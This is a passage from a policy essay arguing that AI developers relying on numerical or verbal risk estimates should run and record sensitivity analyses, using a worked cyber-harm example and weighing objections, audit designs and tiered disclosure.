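A risk estimate depends on many choices that a reader can't see, and each may look reasonable by itself. Suppose an analyst using the example model has two defensible values for each of three inputs. Execution could be 50% or 57% and privilege escalation 60% or 70%, depending on whether the analyst uses the most likely value or the mean of a fitted curve. Experts disagree on whether groups make 10 or 15 attempts a year. The eight combinations give yearly harms from $270 million to $539 million, and only one exceeds $500 million.

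A developer that wants to release a product has a reason to report $270 million, and it could do so without lying because it could defend every input. Requiring it to report the results of other input combinations too would remove much of the benefit of choosing the one that gives $270 million.

A requirement would also make estimates easier to compare. If one company reports a mean with independent inputs and another reports a median with correlated ones, the difference between their estimates may have nothing to do with their products. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the EU Code has already discussed combining their forecasts of future capabilities into a single industry view. Combining them sensibly requires knowing what each company assumed.

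A sensitivity analysis can also help the developer decide what to test next. CSET explains that under the EU Code, the findings of risk modelling should inform the design of model evaluations. For example, if the number of attempts could change the verdict but the collection rate couldn't, the next test should measure how much faster attackers work with AI.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to rules of this kind is that companies will satisfy the wording and learn nothing. A developer that starts from $270 million could easily do this by raising each of the three disputed inputs to its higher value, one at a time. The results would be $308 million, $315 million and $405 million, which all pass, although raising all three inputs together gives $539 million. The developer could also raise all six inputs in the model by 10% at once and report $478 million, which passes too.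 But the 10% has no connection with the evidence, which leaves execution anywhere between 20% and 90%. A rule must therefore specify where the ranges come from and require some tests that change several inputs together.

Officials may also take "the result was robust" to mean "the system is safe", particularly if a law required the test. The workshop's experts had a similar concern about detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Regulators can make this misreading less likely by requiring the developer to list, next to the result, what the model leaves out. They can't rule it out, which is a reason not to treat a passed test as permission to release the system.

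The added work is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Once a model exists, running it again with other inputs takes little time. Obtaining credible ranges from experts takes the most work, but a company that makes a numerical claim should have done that already. The EU chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. The burden would be harder to justify for a small firm, and the Code already lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports.

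The burden on regulators may be the larger problem. The same drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and workshop participants described both risk modelling and AI evaluation as under-resourced. A requirement will mainly produce paperwork if nobody has time to read the analyses.

Disclosure is a more serious difficulty in cyber and biological risk. Attackers could learn from a published sensitivity analysis which step holds them back most, and they could get ideas from a list of scenarios. The workshop's participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and only trusted technical bodies get detailed scenarios and values. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. That won't always be true, because the structure of a biological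 model may itself describe a route to a weapon.

Existing rules separate audiences in this way. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full report and the public gets a summary without sensitive details, if one is necessary. California exempts developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from its public records law, according to CalMatters' copy of the legislative summary. For a sensitivity analysis, the public version could include the range of results and whether the verdict changed, but omit which attack step was responsible.

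The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a requirement would discourage companies from using numbers. If only numerical estimates bring extra work and scrutiny, a company can avoid both by calling the risk "moderate", which the EU Code allows. The best reply is to require sensitivity analyses for verbal ratings too. A company that calls a risk "moderate" can still say which assumptions would raise it to "high", and how likely those assumptions are to be true.

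Companies may also fear that an honest range will be used against them in court. Workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules, which would protect a company that reports a danger in good faith before it has a fix. The protection should cover reporting but not the later decision to release. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by disclosing a danger and then ignoring it.

### Four ways to write the duty

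| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General duty to analyse uncertainty | Suits any model and doesn't go out of date | A 10% test would probably satisfy it |
| Fixed minimum set of tests | Results are comparable and easy to check | Companies may tune their models to the tests |
| Duty only where a numerical limit decides the matter | Puts the effort where an error matters most | Rewards companies that avoid numbers |
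| Independent re-running | Makes it harder to hide favourable choices | Needs skilled staff and access to secret details |

A general duty would add little to the EU Code, which already asks companies to explain uncertainties. A fixed set is more useful if it is short. Circular A-4's two discount rates are a good example, because every agency reports both and readers can compare the results. For AI risk models, the minimum could be four tests:

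1. Move each input across its full stated range.
2. Give the widest input a second, differently shaped distribution.
3. Calculate the result with independent inputs and again with inputs that rise and fall together.
4. Change one assumption about the structure, such as whether a failed attacker can try again.

These tests won't suit every model. Someone estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system may have no evidence from which to set a range, and will invent one if the rules require it. Developers should be able to replace a test if they explain why.

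Having an outsider re-run the analysis deals best with the incentive problem, but only if the outsider questions the inputs. An auditor who runs the developer's code with the developer's ranges will get the same result, while one who replaces 10 attempts with 15 and uses the higher success rates will find the $539 million result. Touzet and colleagues outline such a system, in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The EU Code already requires outside evaluators for tests of the AI model in most cases, but not for the calculation of harm.

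The workshop's experts thought that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and then audit it. The paper also lists random assignment of auditors as a subject for research. Random assignment seems promising, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one with convenient opinions.

Whatever the design, regulators should be careful about how they penalise a bad result. Suppose a regulator rejects any system whose range of results crosses $500 million. With the other inputs at their usual values, a developer that honestly puts execution between 20% and 90% has an upper result of $567 million and fails. A competitor with no better evidence that claims 40% to 60% has an upper result of $378 million and passes. Such a rule would give companies a reason to understate their uncertainty. A regulator should ask for evidence whenever a range is narrow, and can respond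 to a wide range with conditions, such as a staged release that collects the missing data.

On balance, the arguments favour a limited requirement. A company that relies on a risk estimate, in numbers or in words, to justify releasing a system would have to run the short set of tests, and the regulator or an independent auditor could repeat them with other inputs. Estimates used for research, early exploration or ranking safeguards would be exempt. The case for this requirement rests more on companies' incentive to choose favourable inputs than on proof that such rules reduce harm, so a regulator should start with guidance and check after a few years whether any analysis has changed a decision.

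### A minimum record of input choices

None of these designs works unless the developer writes down what it chose. A record is also worth having without any requirement, because it costs little and lets someone else run the tests later. For execution in the example model, it could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Chance that an attempt gets code running on the victim's machines, without AI help |
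| Distribution | Beta, with 90% of the probability between 20% and 90% and a mean of 57% |
| Basis | Analysts' judgement, informed by a security company's alert data |
| Strength of evidence | Weak |
| Alternative considered | A beta that peaks at 50% and has a mean of 50% |
| Effect of the alternative | Yearly harm falls from $359 million to $315 million |
| Value at which the decision changes | About 79%, for a limit of $500 million |
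| Links with other inputs | Skilled attackers probably do better at every step, but the model treats the steps' rates as independent |
| Chosen by and when | Analyst's name and date, before the first run |
| Reason to revise | A few dozen reliable incident records, or signs that attackers have changed their methods |
| Who may see it | Regulator and auditor; the public sees the strength of evidence and whether the verdict changed |

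The strength rating comes from risk science, where analysts label the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating doesn't grade the quality of the work. A careful assessment with little data would get a weak rating but could still be better than one with plenty of data and hidden assumptions. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" to present results in a standard form, and say researchers still need to test whether it helps readers.

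The entry on reasons to revise follows the workshop's advice to track the evidence and the level of confidence behind each assumption. Participants broadly agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a newly documented kind of attack, should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule isn't enough. Under the EU Code, companies have to update their reports when something undermines their case for safety and, for their most capable models, generally at least every six months. If they have recorded the evidence behind each assumption, they can see which inputs a new incident affects without rebuilding the whole model.

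A few entries apply to the model as a whole. Before seeing any results, the developer should state which figure it will compare with the limit, such as the mean or the chance of exceeding the limit. It should list the scenarios it left out and keep the code, so that an auditor can reproduce the calculation. It should log every full run, including the ones it didn't use, because an auditor who sees only the $270 million result can't tell whether the developer tried the other seven combinations.
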